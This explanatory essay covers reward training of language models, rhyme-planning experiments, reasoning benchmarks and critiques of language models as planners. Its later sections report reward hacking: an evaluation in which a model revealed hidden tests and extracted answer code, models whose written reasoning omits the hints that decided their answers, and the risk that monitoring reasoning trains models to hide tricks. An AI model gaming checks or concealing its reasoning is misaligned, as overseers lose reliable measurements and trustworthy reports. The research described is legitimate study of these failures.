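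*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that when the reward depends only on the result, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This is the Law of Effect applied to a whole chain of reasoning. If a right answer included two useless calculations, the program strengthens those too, as Michie strengthened every move of a winning game. Over many questions, only the steps that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones gain strength.

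The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A single success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, as does a single failure on an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias in the method toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

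If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the group average and the model learns nothing from them. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that groups of answers to hard questions often give little guidance for this reason. A model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time. Thorndike's experiments had the same limit, because he could not reward a cat for pulling a loop if it never touched the loop.

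### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reward without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its answers grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. DeepSeek took this as a sign that reward alone can teach a model to reason.

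Reward can only select among answers that the model already produces, which leaves open where new behaviour comes from, a question Staddon and Simmelhag had raised about pigeons. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it came from the base model, the model before reward training. They gave base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a large base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version in 128 attempts.

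Two invented problems show how this can happen.

| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved in one attempt | 2% | 45% |
| Average solved in 256 attempts | 99% | 50% |

Reward training has made this model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. *AGPO* (2026) gives a reason why. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of known right answers lowers that of everything else, including right answers that the model hasn't yet tried. Learning from wrong answers has an advantage here, because it rules out one path and leaves the others open. (Thorndike's revised law made the same distinction between reward and punishment.)

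Lucky guesses could have helped the base models in mathematics, so Yue's group read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems. For 24 of them, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. The group found the same pattern in programming, where an answer is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

Their result is convincing for the models they tested, but an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt. Similarly, Thorndike's cats could already claw at a loop before training, but they still learned from their trials in box A.

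*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a position between these two. It points out that the chance of finishing a long chain of steps falls exponentially with the chain's length. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If reward training raises that rate to 95 per cent, the model will complete the solution 36 per cent of the time. It can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, only because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

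A model can also learn to solve new problems while its average score falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some that a model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. When the researchers trained only on the hardest questions, the model outperformed its base version on difficult tests, even with 256 attempts.

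The clearest test of where strategies come from is a controlled experiment by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), *Select and Improve*. They invented a form of arithmetic with scrambled symbols so that a small model could not rely on mathematics it already knew. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. The researchers first taught the model one or both strategies by example, then used reward to train it on longer problems.

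Models trained on only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60 per cent, and those trained on only the backward strategy at about 50 per cent. Models trained on both, which at first chose between them at random, rose to at least 95 per cent because they learned from reward which strategy suited which problem. None of the models developed a new strategy, but they became more accurate at the ones they had, provided the training problems were harder than the earlier examples.

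Language models seem to need practice at combining the skills they already have. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training improved separate mathematical skills but often failed to help on problems that needed two of them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, its smallest model was 69 per cent accurate, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reward training.

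Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable) that were inactive early in reward training and contributed to reasoning by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents errors in arithmetic. Both may be right, since a model can acquire some features while others stay the same.

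Most of the gains in these experiments came from models choosing better among the strategies they already had and carrying them out more reliably. Reward training can also extend what a model can do, but there is little evidence that it creates new strategies. Krishnamurthy's group saw no new strategy, but they trained a small model for at most 1,000 steps, so their result is weak evidence about the much longer training that the leading companies use.

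### Learning without changing a weight

A deployed model's behaviour changes during a conversation even though its weights don't. Each token it generates depends on the text in its context, which includes the user's instructions, its own earlier output and the results of any actions it has taken. If a user invents a word and gives three examples of its use, the model will usually use the word correctly from then on.

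A language model with frozen weights resembles *E. coli* in that both follow a fixed rule with a short memory, but the model's memory can hold more. The bacterium's memory holds only a recent chemical concentration, whereas the model's context can record that opening one file caused an error and opening another did not. The model can use that record to repeat what worked, as Jane Wang's network did, even though its rule stays fixed.

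A language model's context can also contain a model of the task. A prompt could describe the T-maze and its two foods, then add that the cheese has gone bad. If the language model answers "turn right", away from the cheese, it has used the new information without first having to try the bad cheese. But one correct answer to such an easy puzzle is weak evidence of planning, because the training data contains many similar stories.

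Whether this counts as learning depends on how long a change has to last. Within a conversation, the model can try actions and keep using what works. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the model loses what it found unless someone has saved its notes.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that predicts one token at a time can still have a reason to look ahead. A comment in *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. When asked what we call someone who studies the stars, a model has to write "An" before "astronomer". It can't choose reliably between "A" and "An" unless it has some idea of the next word.

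In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, or it might have chosen the word first and written the line to lead up to it.

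The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. When they added features for planned words in 25 other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. In the "rabbit" poem, changing the features affected the rhyme only when they did so at the line break.

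This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word in advance and builds a line around it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Outside researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they turned to models with public weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 of them in *What's the plan?* (2026). They changed each model's activity at the end of the first line, using the average difference in activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. The second line then tended to end with the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. The researchers conclude that planning of this kind is universal in such models.

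That conclusion is too strong. In many cases the change worked best at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme for the second. A model that used that word only when it reached the end of the second line would also produce the new rhyme. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, which is better evidence of planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished information a model stores from information it uses. In the largest models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 per cent of lines. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including one with 70 billion weights. Those models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line.

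Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar replacement in small models. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He describes this as a limit on Anthropic's finding, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller than Claude.

Planning one word ahead seems to be easier. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked five models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" to fit "accountant". Switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, though, even the larger models seldom prepared for the rhyme far in advance.

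These experiments show models choosing a goal and working towards it, which is only part of planning as this reference uses the word. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so Claude may have weighed one against the other, but nobody has shown that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word.

### Is written reasoning planning?

Models trained on checkable answers usually write a chain of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that one move would block the next, drops that move and chooses another, it has compared actions by their predicted results before taking any. That meets the definition of planning, provided the written reasoning determines the choice.

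Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and leading sceptic, has argued that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way, since some problems need more work than others. This is a good objection to a model that answers at once, but it is weaker when the model can write thousands of tokens first, because each token adds computation that later tokens can build on.

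In 2024 Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, on puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. It solved 98 per cent of the small ones, far more than earlier language models had, and about 24 per cent of larger ones that needed 20 to 40 moves. When the group replaced the words for blocks and moves in the small puzzles with misleading ones and left the logic unchanged, the model solved 53 per cent. Changing the words should not affect a planner that follows rules, so the model was relying partly on familiar wording.

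A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the scores of all the language models, but by less than in earlier tests. By 2025 the best models could produce long, valid plans, but their remaining sensitivity to names suggests that they did not do so entirely by working through the rules.

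A model may reach a valid plan by some process other than the reasoning it writes out first. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, who nudged models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the right answer to every sample question. The models often chose the wrong answer and wrote a plausible argument for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions given to newer reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

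Maar's group counts such cases as planning because the model settles on an answer first and then writes towards it, as Claude did with "rabbit". That fairly describes how the model produced the text, but it means the model did not use the written argument to choose its answer. To find out whether a particular chain of reasoning affects the answer, an experimenter has to change a step and see whether the answer changes, as researchers did when they altered the routes in the Sokoban network.

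### Games with no instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the non-profit ARC Prize, the player has to discover the rules, whereas a puzzle in words states them. Each game is a small grid that changes when the player acts, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player must explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and find a way to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores badly even if it eventually succeeds. A deployed model can't change its weights between moves, so any improvement during a game has to come through its context.

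When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, although people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar scores for two later models, 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent under different ones.

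In the standard condition, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In the other condition, it uses OpenAI's own system, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. The table shows how Astra's score varied with the amount of reasoning it could do.

| Reasoning setting | Notes only | OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
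| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's system, the model scored higher at the lowest reasoning setting than its best score with notes alone. The model's memory of the game therefore mattered more than how long it reasoned, which fits the idea that it learns through its context.

Astra's notes also look like a model and a plan. It developed its own shorthand for where objects were, what each control did and the sequence of moves to make. One note lists, in order, three changes to the lengths of two moving parts. With OpenAI's system and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate test where it could run its own programs, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened.

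This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model with fixed weights can explore an unfamiliar world, form a model of it and plan. The games were new, so stored values for particular situations would not explain the result. The high score also rules out the slow, repeated trials that simple model-free learning needs. But ARC Prize did not alter Astra's notes to see whether its moves would change, so the evidence that Astra followed its notes comes from comparing them with its moves.

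The games are also small, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. A version of the spoiled-cheese test would be easy to add. After a language model had learned a game, an experimenter could tell it that touching a particular object now ended the game. If its first move then took a new route, it would have used its knowledge of the game to change a plan that had always worked.

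### Rewarding the score

The program that checks an answer can reward only what it measures. Suppose that three of the four answers to a programming problem are honest attempts that fail, and the fourth passes by finding the hidden tests and copying the expected results. The copied answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a real solution would, and training makes copying more likely. Thorndike's cats similarly learned to lick themselves because licking opened the door.

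METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that this kind of behaviour can distort its measurements. In June it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it put code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

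| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting estimate could have been anything from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The test doesn't show that reward training caused the cheating. METR thinks the wording of the tasks also affects how often the model cheats, and the model could have read about such tricks. Reward training would still favour these tricks wherever the checking program accepted them. Cheating isn't evidence against planning either, since a model that submits code to expose the tests and then uses what it finds has taken one step to make a later one possible.

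Punishing a model for writing about cheating might make the problem worse. If a monitor lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a trick, training will favour reasoning that leaves the trick out, whether or not the model still uses it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against the written reasoning. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions.)

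### Sutton, LeCun and the companies

Richard Sutton, who helped invent temporal-difference learning, doubts that language models are the right starting point. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the models learn to imitate what people say, not to predict what will happen. In his view, they have no real goal, and in ordinary use they don't learn from the consequences of their actions. In an essay that year, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, called for agents that learn throughout their lives from their own experience.

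Sutton is right that a deployed model's weights don't change in response to its mistakes. Reward training gives the model a kind of goal and a check that doesn't depend on imitating anyone, but only before deployment. Astra's play is harder to fit with his view, because the model predicted the effects of its actions and corrected itself when it was wrong. But what it learned would disappear with its context, whereas a rat that has learned a maze still remembers it on later days.

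Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects mainly to how language models choose what to do. In a 2022 paper he proposed a machine that would use a separate model of the world, trained largely by observation, to search for the actions with the best predicted results. He has also argued that a system that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being a fatal mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being sound.

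The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained by reward often backtrack after an error, and the training also makes errors rarer. LeCun's other argument, that a planner needs a model of what actions do, fits the evidence better. Astra did well when it built such a model, although it did so in text and code rather than in a separate part of the network. None of these tests shows whether a language model could do the same in the physical world, where it would have to learn from cameras and touch.

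OpenAI and DeepSeek take the opposite view, that reward can teach a language model to reason. When OpenAI announced its o1 models in 2024, it reported that their scores rose steadily both with more reward training and with more time to reason before answering. It also claimed that the models had learned to recognise their mistakes and try another approach. The scores are evidence that the method works, but they don't settle the question Yue's group raised, which is whether the training taught the models to try another approach or made them do more often what they had already picked up from text. Outsiders can repeat that group's comparison on R1 because DeepSeek has published its base version, but OpenAI has not published the base version of o1.
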